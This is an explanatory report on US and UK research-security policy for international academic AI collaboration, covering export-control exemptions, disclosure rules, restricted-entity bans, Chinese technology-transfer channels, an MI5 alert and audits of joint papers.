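# Research security risks in international academic AI collaboration

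## What research security means, and why AI research is hard to protect

Research security means protecting research from misappropriation, foreign interference and uses that harm national security. In AI, the concern is mostly American and mostly about China. US officials fear that the Chinese military and intelligence services gain useful knowledge through joint papers, visiting students and shared code, often without anyone breaking a law. Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. For example, software that finds tumours in scans is similar to software that finds vehicles in satellite images.

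Three older systems overlap with research security. Export control requires a licence before certain goods, software and technical information go to foreign countries or foreign people. Under classification, the government marks information as secret so that only cleared people may see it. Research integrity is honesty in proposing, doing and reporting research, and its classic offences are fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Funders would see a research security problem in a professor who hides a paid post at a foreign university, even if the professor has exported nothing controlled, leaked no secret and faked no data. The boundary between research security and research integrity remains unsettled. In *Protecting American Innovation*, testimony to a House committee, Keiser (2026), research security chief at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), says that the agency, a main funder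 of university science, is still funding studies of what separates the two.

### Open by default

US policy starts from the principle that university science should be open. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985, when the Eastern Bloc was acquiring Western technology for its armed forces. The directive nonetheless made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research here means basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. Where national security requires control, the government may classify a project, but it is not supposed to create a partly secret status for unclassified work.

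JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a study for the NSF by a group of scientists who advise the US government, records two reaffirmations of the directive. Condoleezza Rice wrote one for the Bush administration in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and Ashton Carter wrote the other at the Pentagon in 2010. The directive remains in effect, though *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, says its premise is under pressure.

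NSDD-189 allows restrictions set by statute, of which export control matters most here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items. One BIS section, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, keeps Reagan's principle almost intact. Results of fundamental research fall outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. This holds even if a journal rejects the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Mayer Brown reads the exemption as generally applying regardless of the partner's nationality, including to work with nationals of countries of concern.

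Researchers can lose the exemption fairly easily. If a team keeps a result proprietary, that result can become subject to the regulations again. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable material or its own confidential information, but giving the sponsor the right to approve publication forfeits the exemption. So does a private confidentiality agreement between professor and sponsor, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*. The exemption also covers only the information that the research produces. Controlled equipment and any controlled technology brought in for the work stay controlled.

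A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, explains that a release can happen through a look at plans, a conversation or hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule does not cover naturalised citizens or US permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

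### The case for treating it as research integrity

In 2019 the NSF asked JASON whether this arrangement still worked, and whether some areas of fundamental research needed tighter control. JASON's members saw both classified and public evidence. They found problems connected with the actions of the Chinese government and its institutions: researchers who did not report outside commitments, and collaborations in which only one side shared. But they concluded that many of the problems of foreign influence "can be addressed within the framework of research integrity".

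In one of JASON's examples, a professor runs a federally funded laboratory at home and an undisclosed laboratory abroad on related work, and results from the first help the second win funding. In another, a foreign student must send progress reports to a former mentor in the student's home country who had no part in the work. Disclosure would address much of the problem in both cases, because the professor's home university could check whether the two laboratories overlap and the student's supervisor could decide what goes into the reports. JASON therefore wanted universities and the NSF to treat a failure to disclose as a presumptive breach of research integrity, with consequences like those for scientific misconduct.

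JASON rejected restricting whole fields of research, and AI was its first example. AI is used in biology, chemistry, physics, materials science, mechanical engineering and social science, so nobody can say where a controlled field called "AI" would begin. Researchers also move easily between fields, and a chemist who has learned to code may take a job in AI. JASON also considered controlled unclassified information, a middle category for material that is sensitive but not secret. To protect a field that way, the government would have to treat new work as "born controlled", restricted until a reviewer released it, and researchers could no longer count on publishing.

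This is a good argument against controlling a field, but it helps less with a fully disclosed partnership. If a professor works openly with a laboratory that serves the Chinese military, the professor has broken no integrity rule. For such decisions, JASON offered questions to consider before entering a partnership, which leaves much to the judgement of researchers and universities. JASON also called the scale and scope of the problem "poorly defined" and put details of specific concerns in a classified appendix, where outsiders cannot assess them.

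### China's routes to foreign AI

In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, published three months before the JASON report, Hannas and Chang (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described how foreign AI technology reaches China. They worked largely from what Chinese institutions publish in Chinese, including recruitment notices and the websites of laboratories, science associations and technology transfer centres. They also used the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, which calls for "special channels and policies" to recruit top AI researchers, and the ministry plans that followed it. One exchange body under the state agency for foreign experts listed some 6,570 transfers of foreign know-how, including work on human-computer interaction from Iowa State University.

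Hannas and Chang sort technology transfer routes into legal, illegal and extralegal. Legal routes include conferences, enrolment at US universities, joint research agreements, company purchases and the mining of patents. Illegal routes include breach of contract, copyright infringement, computer intrusion, theft by insiders and traditional espionage. Extralegal transfers go through bodies that outsiders don't scrutinise, so outsiders can't know whether a given transfer is lawful. These bodies include technology transfer centres, business parks for returning scholars, front organisations for government offices, and Sino-American professional associations, some of which claim more than 10,000 members. Foreign talent recruitment programmes also fall into this category. They are state-backed schemes that pay or otherwise reward scientists abroad for working for the sponsoring country. Under a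 "two bases" arrangement, the recruit stays abroad and sends information to China.

Most of these routes were in use for AI. Hannas and Chang searched for AI specialists in the Thousand Talents Plan, the best-known recruitment programme, and found so many that they stopped at 100. These were overwhelmingly from the United States and typically professors. Calls for start-ups by returning scholars placed AI eighth among the fields sought in 2018 and second in 2019. Hannas and Chang think early access matters especially in AI because algorithms are abstract, so learning of an idea early matters more than physical access.

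Their central judgement is that "the main practices enabling AI-related transfers are not illegal", and that many of the transfers, possibly most, are unmonitored and unknown outside China. They made five recommendations, none of them a general ban on collaboration:

1. A task force under the Director of National Intelligence should collect data on transfers of AI and other technology.
2. Experts from government, industry and universities should agree standards for judging which transfers benefit the United States and the world. Hannas and Chang did not propose a list of forbidden technologies.
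3. Counterintelligence officials should lead an outreach programme to tell companies, universities, foreign governments and foreign students about the risks and penalties.
4. The government should encourage foreign students and researchers to stay, with a clear path to residence and citizenship for those in AI.
5. The country should enlarge its own scientific workforce through school curricula, scholarships and cheap loans.

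The evidence of intent is much stronger than the evidence of results. A notice seeking AI specialists proves that an office wanted them, but not that anyone came or brought anything useful. Hannas and Chang present their examples as representative and do not attempt a full count, and they knew of no metric for which country gains more from joint laboratories. They also excluded espionage cases, which weakens the central judgement because the study cannot show how much of the total is legal without them. Their descriptions of coordination conflict. Their summary has the Chinese state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora responding "in lockstep", but earlier they describe much of the network as disorganised and duplicative, and they note that the associations differ in how far they identify with China.

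*Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation and China's progress* (Hannas, 2023), testimony to a House subcommittee, adds cases and tougher remedies to this early statement. It reports that research in 2020 found more than 100 participants in the Thousand Talents programme supporting Chinese AI programmes, chiefly from the United States and Europe. A wider search in 2021 found references to AI in every talent programme the team checked. The three classes are unchanged, and four years after the early statement there was still no measure of volume. An appendix by Hannas and Chang proposes that nobody with a federal research grant should belong to a talent programme of a designated threat country. Hannas also asks for a national centre to analyse foreign science from public information, arguing that effective measures depend on timely data "which we lack".

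### One paper, six things exchanged

Suppose a US professor with an unclassified federal grant and a colleague at a Chinese university write a computer-vision paper on tracking moving objects in video. The method could count cars at a junction or follow one from a drone. They plan to publish everything and have accepted no limits on publication. One of the colleague's doctoral students, a Chinese citizen, spends a year in the professor's lab. Nothing in the project is classified, so the remaining question is whether export controls apply.

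| What passes | In this project | Do export rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Calls and drafts | No, as part of research meant for publication |
| Code | A shared repository, public once the paper is out | No, but any part the team keeps proprietary can come back under the rules |
| Data | Labelled street footage from public sources | No, though a sponsor's controlled technical data would stay controlled |
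| Trained model | The numerical weights learned in training, released with the paper | No, as a result meant for publication |
| Computing time | The colleague logs in from China to a US cluster | Not on the Commerce Department's long-standing view |
| Tacit knowledge | What the student learns by working there that papers and code do not convey | Only if someone releases controlled technology |

Whether a transfer covered by the rules needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use.

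The law on trained models has been the least stable. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal that May, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Then, on 12 June 2026, the department told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat a model itself as controlled technology and access to it as an export. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude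 Fable 5* dates the end of the order to 30 June. None of this applied to a vision model intended for publication. But if the professor's group had been writing its code with Fable 5, both the visiting student and the professor would have suddenly lost access, because Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice and switched the models off for everyone.

Export controls treat shipping a controlled chip to a colleague abroad differently from letting them use it over the internet. Shipping the chip is an export of goods, and the fundamental research exemption does not apply. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would give the bureau power over such access. Funders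 can act sooner on machines they pay for, and Keiser reported that the NSF had added safeguards on access to its own machines in 2026.

In a year in the laboratory, the student learns which settings make training collapse, how to spot bad labels and when to distrust a good score. This knowledge may be worth more than anything in the repository. Nobody plans to write most of it down, so it doesn't fit neatly under an exemption for results "intended to be published". It hardly needs an exemption, because the deemed-export rule applies only to controlled technology. On any ordinary reading, that doesn't include general skill at training vision networks, so the student can lawfully take it home. A funder can ask who pays the student, what reports the scholarship requires and whether the professor also holds a post in China. The first US rules, which came before the bans, were largely an attempt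 to get answers to such questions.

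## How US rules moved from disclosure to bans

On 14 January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which set research security policy for the whole federal government. It directed agencies that fund research to ask applicants for the same information about their posts at home and abroad, all support for their research, and any part in a foreign talent recruitment programme. Until then agencies had used their own forms and definitions, so a professor's answers could meet one funder's requirements but not another's. Falling short could have serious consequences, because the Justice Department's China Initiative was then prosecuting researchers over undisclosed Chinese ties.

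The Biden administration kept the memorandum and issued guidance on it in January 2022. Researchers had to disclose both money and in-kind support, which could include a visitor paid from abroad. Agencies could impose penalties ranging from rejecting a proposal to barring someone from federal funding, and the guidance encouraged researchers to correct earlier mistakes in their disclosures. It did not prohibit work with Chinese laboratories. A funder that learned of a foreign post could check for double funding or conflicting duties before deciding on funding.

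NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to certify that they run a security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export-control training. The White House science office did not settle the details until July 2024. Its guidelines gave agencies six months to submit plans and about six more to put them into effect. Institutions would then have up to 18 months to comply. Even if agencies kept to this schedule, some universities would not have to comply fully until around the start of 2027.

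NSF had planned to introduce a new set of certifications on 10 October 2025, under its Important Notice 149. After a lapse in government funding, NSF (2025) told universities they would have to make them with every proposal from 2 December.

### What the CHIPS and Science Act added

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 turned one kind of foreign tie from something to disclose into something forbidden. Federally funded researchers may not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program, which the Act defines with two tests. First, the programme must offer the researcher something of value, which can be as slight as an honorific title or free travel, in exchange for at least one of the following:

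- passing on, without authority, intellectual property or non-public information that a US organisation owns or that a federal grant produced;
- having to recruit other people to the programme;
- taking a job or setting up a laboratory or company abroad, in breach of the terms of a federal grant;
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- taking on work that duplicates a federal grant or limits the researcher's capacity to carry it out;
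- having to win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as recipient;
- having to leave the US employer or funder out of the acknowledgements;
- having to hide the programme from either of them;
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the terms of the grant.

Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern, an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of State can add others.

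A professor can hold an ordinary visiting post at a Chinese university if they disclose it and it doesn't conflict with the grant. JASON would already have treated much of the conduct covered by the first test as a breach of research integrity. When they apply and every year afterwards, researchers certify that they belong to no such programme. The Act also protects publishing, advising foreign students, and conferences and projects built on open and reciprocal exchange, but this protection doesn't apply if a listed institution or programme funds, organises or manages the activity.

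Researchers named in a proposal must also have completed security training within the year before they apply. Universities must disclose foreign funding to NSF, and NSF's *Important Notice* specifies a yearly report of support worth $50,000 or more from any source associated with a country of concern, including gifts, contracts and money received indirectly. The reporting requirement applies only to institutions that NSF funds directly.

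The Act also required NSF to set up an independent body to share information on security risks. Its job is to compile incident reports, look for patterns in them, develop standard ways of assessing risk and advise universities. NSF launched it in July 2024 as two groups: the SECURE Center, led by the University of Washington, and a companion analysis group, led by Texas A&M University. Their combined funding is $67 million over five years.

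Melissa Flagg and Zachary Arnold of CSET had proposed something similar but larger in *A New Institutional Approach to Research Security in the United States* (2021). They noted that 78% of American research and development is funded outside the federal government, where agencies have little authority and many researchers are wary of law enforcement. They proposed a clearinghouse run jointly by universities, companies, philanthropies and government, with a presence in the busiest research regions. Like that clearinghouse, the SECURE Center is meant to share information without policing anyone. But it depends on one federal agency for funding and grew out of a law about federally funded research. This leaves a gap for AI, because companies do much of the frontier work.

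### From reviewing risks to checking lists

At first, funders acted on disclosures case by case. The Pentagon's policy of June 2023 gave reviewers a matrix covering talent programmes, foreign funding, patents and ties to listed organisations. Reviewers could approve a project, ask for changes such as giving up a foreign post, or refuse funding. In 2024 NSF announced its own version, the TRUST framework, beginning with quantum science. It covered appointments with listed organisations, failures to disclose, and foreseeable national security uses of the research.

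A restricted-party list names foreign organisations with which the US government limits or bans dealings. These reviews already used the lists as evidence of risk. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tells its researchers that working with a listed organisation counts as high risk and may lead a funder to freeze an award or require specific safeguards.

The first ban was based on the Section 1286 list, which Congress created through the defence act for fiscal 2019 to name foreign institutions and talent programmes that threaten defence-funded research. Congress later barred defence funding for fundamental research done with the listed institutions. In January 2026, a Pentagon memo moved the department towards a general prohibition based on restricted-party lists.

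NSF followed on 8 July 2026 with a letter to the research community numbered NSF 26-022. The policy announced in NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* bars the use of NSF money for research in collaboration with listed organisations or their employees. Senior and key personnel on a grant also may not hold a post with a listed organisation or take research support from one during the grant. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the agency as moving from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

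NSF argues that because the government has found that these organisations' behaviour warrants restrictions, reducing the risk project by project "is not sufficient". Its letter gives no example of a project where safeguards failed. The argument is also weaker for some lists than for others. Appendix A of the letter contains 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements*. Lower figures usually count the seven issuing bodies, or only the lists that matter most to universities. The University of California, San Francisco points out that the government made these lists under different laws and for different purposes. For example, one of the issuing bodies, the Federal Communications Commission, deals with telecommunications equipment, and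 a listing there may be well founded but have little bearing on the risk of writing a paper together.

### Which universities the lists reach

*Science* magazine's report, excerpted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, says the ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions". This overstates the ban's reach in AI, although the lists do include several strong technical universities. RPI names Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) adds the University of Science and Technology of China, Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University.

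But 丁香园's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article from a Chinese medical platform, found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University under the university's own name. These include the Chinese universities best known for AI. A laboratory or affiliate of an unlisted university may still be listed separately. Agencies also update the lists regularly, so a partner's status can change during a grant.

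The ban was not yet in force in early December 2026. NSF had intended to start it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, along with a rewritten grants guide. The draft guide received more than 3,000 comments, and NSF published a revised version on 28 October and took comments on it until 27 November. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, published on 4 December, McKenzie (2026) still called the restrictions "proposed" and described them as a watered-down version of NSF's earlier plans.

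The revision makes the ban more workable. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked NSF for tying the ban to specific named lists and for keeping the protection for conferences and open, reciprocal exchanges. FASEB had asked for "targeted, defined measures", and universities can at least check a named list.

The meaning of "collaboration" is much harder to check. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that NSF's letter left the term undefined, and advises clients to consider joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and multi-institution projects. RPI tells its staff to assume that co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work counts. Researchers and a university official must certify compliance with each proposal. Knowingly making a false certification can bring penalties under the False Claims Act, which treats recklessness as knowledge.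 A careful university lawyer will therefore read "collaboration" broadly, and universities will never submit some projects that NSF would have allowed.

### Congress, the White House and the case for tiers

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to go much further. His SAFE Research Act of 2025 would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". Writing joint papers and supervising students would have counted, as would ties from the previous five years. A professor could have lost funding over a paper that was lawful, open and fully disclosed at the time.

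Moolenaar bases his case on his committee's investigations of federally funded work with Chinese institutions, and on the principle that public money should not fund work with Chinese organisations that threaten national security. He called this common sense in a statement welcoming the NSF ban (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The principle is reasonable for a laboratory that designs missiles, but the SAFE Research Act applied it to people with far looser connections.

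Universities and scientists objected that rules already existed and that the United States also gains from these ties. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, urges lawmakers in its summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) to consider existing measures before adding new ones that could be duplicative or counterproductive. The Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson told *Science*, in remarks republished by the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), that a recent paper of his on quantum matter had depended on computing resources from collaborators in China, some of them his former students. He saw no military use for the work in the foreseeable future. His example applies only partly to AI, because a computer-vision researcher could less easily say the same.

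The House put the SAFE Research Act into its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025. On 19 May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a successor, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which went to the House science committee. Like a Senate bill of the same name, it would forbid the use of federal research awards for any collaboration with an organisation on a government restricted list. This is narrower than the SAFE Research Act because it restricts what a grant may pay for and applies to named organisations. But the draft House bill defined collaboration broadly enough to include visiting-scholar appointments, joint supervision of students and access to datasets or software.

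Ten days later the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would reach beyond the lists to whole countries. It would stop federal award money from supporting collaboration with a wide range of them, according to Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (2026). 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a report in *Science*, gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recruited from Berkeley. Federally funded scientists could still work with Yaghi under NSF's ban, but not under OMB's rule.

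Congress passed a spending law that delayed the OMB grant rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Congress Froze the OMB Grant Rule Until December 11* (2026), an article by the grant-writing software company Granted. Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, also reported that the White House had to wait until mid-December. NSF's ban doesn't depend on what happens to the rule. FASEB reports that NSF removed the language in its guide that anticipated OMB's changes and will address those changes once they are final.

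The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, proposed in April 2026 to sort collaborations into tiers of risk instead. Tobin Smith of the AAU made the underlying argument the following month, in remarks quoted in *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* (Brainard, 2026). He accepted some oversight and wanted the risk assessed in each collaboration, but feared that agencies were starting to care more about who the co-authors were than about the science.

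The choice between a list of banned partners and a review that sorts projects into risk tiers depends largely on how well reviewers can judge a particular project. When they can tell harmless projects from dangerous ones, a list is too crude, because it treats a joint paper on pure mathematics with Beihang like one on drone navigation and misses a dangerous project at an unlisted university. But reviewers may be unable to judge the risk if the Chinese partner's other work is hidden or an AI method has too many uses to predict. This difficulty is serious for AI. Tiers then give a false sense of precision, while a list is at least consistent and easy to apply. A list also avoids JASON's problem of deciding where a controlled field called "AI" would begin, since it restricts partners rather than topics. Neither side's argument rules out a combined approach, in which a funder could ban work with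 the most clearly military institutions and review the rest.

### The professor's project under each set of rules

Suppose the computer-vision project from the first section has an NSF grant. Export controls allowed nearly all of it, but whether the funders' rules allow it depends on the colleague's employer. The table shows the result for one listed university and for one that appears on no list under its own name.

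| Rule | Colleague at Tsinghua | Colleague at Beihang |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Allowed, if the professor reports it | Allowed, if the professor reports it |
| Case-by-case risk review | Probably allowed, perhaps with conditions | Doubtful: the funder may demand changes or refuse |
| NSF's proposed list ban | Allowed | Barred on the NSF grant |
| OMB's proposed country rule | Barred | Barred |

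At the disclosure stage, the professor reports any post in China and any outside support, including a visiting student whose scholarship comes from abroad. If the Chinese university also offers the professor an honorary chair, and the contract obliges the professor to recruit other scientists, the chair meets the definition of a malign programme. The professor must then decline it or give up federal funding. Without such terms, the professor only has to disclose the chair.

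The subject of the paper first matters at risk review. The method can track a car from a drone, and the partner is known for aerospace and defence research, so a reviewer has reason to hesitate. The same reviewer might let the same partners work together on tumour scans.

Under the list ban, the subject of the research doesn't matter, so the tumour project with Beihang would be barred while the drone project with Tsinghua could go ahead. The professor could still work with Beihang on something NSF doesn't fund, as long as they took no post or research support from Beihang. NSF's ban was still a proposal in early December 2026, but a professor with a Pentagon grant would already be subject to the Pentagon's stricter approach.

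The visiting student is a harder case. NSF's letter covers employees of listed organisations, which a doctoral student may not be, though RPI reads it more broadly to include anyone who represents a listed institution. Suppose a student from Tsinghua spends the year in the professor's laboratory, then takes a job at Harbin Institute of Technology before the paper is finished. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* states that the NSF-funded collaboration has to stop once a former student joins a listed organisation, even if it began while the student was at the US university. By then the student has learned how to train the model, and Harbin can download the code and weights when the professor publishes them.

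## What documents, court cases and audits show about transfer

It is hard to tell from public sources how often cases like the Harbin student's happen. The evidence comes from Chinese official documents, intelligence warnings, court cases and audits of joint papers. Much of it shows that somebody in China wanted foreign AI technology, or that researchers in two countries worked together. Very little shows AI research passing from a Western university into a Chinese weapon or spying operation.

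### What Chinese diplomats looked for

China's science ministry employs more than 140 science and technology diplomats, stationed in 52 countries. They publish a monthly bulletin of foreign technologies whose owners might work with a Chinese partner. For *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) read every bulletin from 2015 to 2020 and counted 642 projects, belonging to 335 companies, universities, laboratories and individuals in 37 countries. Of the project descriptions, 171 (27%) contained terms related to AI and machine learning. Several companies on the list made software for recognising objects in video or from drones, which is close to the work of the professor in the earlier example.

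The bulletins are good evidence of intent, because Chinese officials wrote them to help Chinese firms find partners. But much of what they wanted was ordinary commercial technology, including a floor-cleaning machine and a biodegradable coffee cup. Only 77 of the projects were American. The bulletins identified the sponsors of 529 projects, including 165 sponsored by universities and 264 by companies.

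To find out whether China got what it wanted, Fedasiuk and colleagues drew 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 entries. Fourteen had partnered with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, eight had not, and there was too little information on the other eight to tell. At one point they call all 14 successful acquisitions, which is too strong. One of the 14 is a South Korean company that attended a conference in Chengdu. Another is a British sensor maker whose former developer took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. A Norwegian firm did sell itself to a Chinese buyer, but the sale happened five days before the embassy filed its report.

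The team also left universities out of the sample because it couldn't systematically confirm whether academics were sharing information with Chinese counterparts. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the list "a signal of intent, not capability", and for universities it can show intent at most.

CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* uses 2019 job data from 45 elite Chinese universities. State-owned defence companies hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them that year and strongly preferred people with advanced degrees. Three quarters of these recruits came from the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that includes Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology.

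These figures support treating the Seven Sons with more caution than other universities. They don't show how many of the recruits had studied abroad or worked with a foreign professor. CSET also found that the vast majority of civilian universities in China have some connection to the defence industry, so having one is almost useless as a test of risk.

The same research also documented company training for lecturers at defence universities, a more direct way to transfer AI skills than joint papers. In 2018 and 2019, 13 US technology companies set up programmes with the Seven Sons, mainly to train lecturers and design courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. Google, Microsoft and Intel were among the companies whose Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures worked with these universities. The Chinese education ministry listed the projects in its documents.

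### How talent programmes recruit people who stay abroad

Recruitment for a talent programme often begins with finding out which scientists have what expertise. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, Chinese diplomats learn this from Chinese professional associations abroad, student and scholar associations, and the United Front, a network of organisations through which the Communist Party builds influence outside the party. Parts of the United Front then offer scientists incentives to share technical information.

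Scientists can transfer knowledge to China without moving there. The Thousand Talents Plan had a short-term track for people who would spend only a couple of months a year in the country, and the "two bases" arrangement that Hannas and Chang described works in a similar way. According to the US Justice Department, Wuhan University of Technology offered Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, a contract with up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory, while Lieber kept the Harvard chair. In return, Lieber was to train young staff and doctoral students, organise conferences, and apply for patents and publish papers in the Wuhan university's name.

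Sponsors can also hide where the money comes from. In 2017 an office of the Communist Party's committee in Hunan province sent at least $178,000 through Chinese universities to research projects in nine countries. A foreign scientist on one of these projects could have disclosed the university as the funder without knowing that the money came from the Party.

A contract like Lieber's proves that a sponsor bought a scientist's time and name, but it doesn't record what the scientist taught anyone. *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* (Daniels, 2023) lists talent tracking and international collaborations among China's methods, but rightly describes tacit knowledge transfer only as a possibility.

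### MI5's warning about a hidden funder

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, published an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 said that the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that it mainly exists to fund academic research that makes the ministry better at espionage. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the institute funded, on topics including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

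If MI5 is right, a spy service was not just seeking research it could use but paying for it. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), a repost of a Guardian report, adds that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence.

The public has not seen that evidence. Neither the Associated Press story *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (ABC News, 2026) nor the rest of the coverage names a paper, project or academic, so outsiders can't check what the AI research was, whether the academics published it, or how it helped anyone to spy. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". How much weight to give the alert depends on how far one trusts MI5, which had some reason to be careful because the British government was trying to improve relations with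 Beijing at the time.

Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) describes the academics' contributions as unknowing, and MI5 did not accuse them of spying. *Imaginary and purely fabricated* (Stan, 2026) reports that some may not have known that CGTRI was paying. But Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to help a foreign intelligence service if the person ought reasonably to know that it would. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that MI5 has made it much harder for anyone to claim they couldn't have known, because the link is now on the public record.

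Universities may still struggle to act on the warning. Wonkhe notes that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that the ultimate source of a foreign partner's money is very hard to trace. If an intelligence service funded the work through an unlisted university, and only the university was named on the paper, a check against a restricted-party list would not detect the intelligence service. Most case-by-case reviews would also miss it, unless someone with intelligence access told the reviewer.

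### How audits of joint papers work

Most of the large numbers in this debate come from matching authors' addresses against lists. An auditor searches a database of scientific papers for those with, for example, at least one author in the United States and one in China, then compares the Chinese addresses with a list of institutions that have military, police or defence-industry ties. Many papers also name their funders, so the auditor can search for American grants. Anyone with the same database and list can repeat the count, which makes these audits much easier to check than an intelligence warning.

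The House Select Committee on the CCP, whose chair wrote the SAFE Research Act, published *Fox in the Henhouse* in September 2025. The report covers about 1,400 papers from a two-year period that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. The papers involved more than 300 Pentagon grants, some of which were still active. Just over half the papers, more than 700, had a partner affiliated with what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

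Other auditors used different lists and got different totals:

- The Center for Research Security and Integrity, or CRSI (2026), looked for Chinese defence laboratories. Li (2026), in *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*, gives its count as nearly 1,800 papers with US collaborators from January 2019 to July 2025.
- Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) matched papers against more than 50 institutes tied to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and found more than 500 US organisations that had worked with them since 2017. Strider sells intelligence on this kind of risk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.
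- For Britain, Strider's *Chinese government exploiting UK universities to advance military technology* (2025) reports more than 8,000 joint papers since 2020, nearly 400 of them with a Chinese military university under US sanctions.

An audit's results depend heavily on which list of institutions it uses. A match with a defence laboratory gives some information about the people who did the work, but a match with a whole university also includes its cancer researchers, so an audit by university name can't help anyone decide which work to refuse. The House committee's definition includes universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, many of them large institutions that do mostly civilian work. Murphy, in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, argues that American universities should be cautious even with the Seven Sons but shouldn't refuse all work with them.

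Filtering by subject matter improves the method. MERICS (2023), a German think tank that studies China, searched AI papers with European co-authors for terms such as "biometrics" and "emotion recognition", and kept those whose Chinese authors worked for police bodies or for civilian institutions close to them. One example is a paper on telling a live face from a photograph or mask, a technique that protects phones from thieves and also makes police face-recognition systems harder to fool.

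The funding totals need more caution than the paper counts. Li reports that the papers in CRSI's audit involved nearly $1 billion in federal funds. A grant named in a paper may have paid only the American authors, and the same grant may have supported dozens of other papers. A total that counts the full value of every grant mentioned can greatly exceed what the joint work cost, and it doesn't mean that China received the money.

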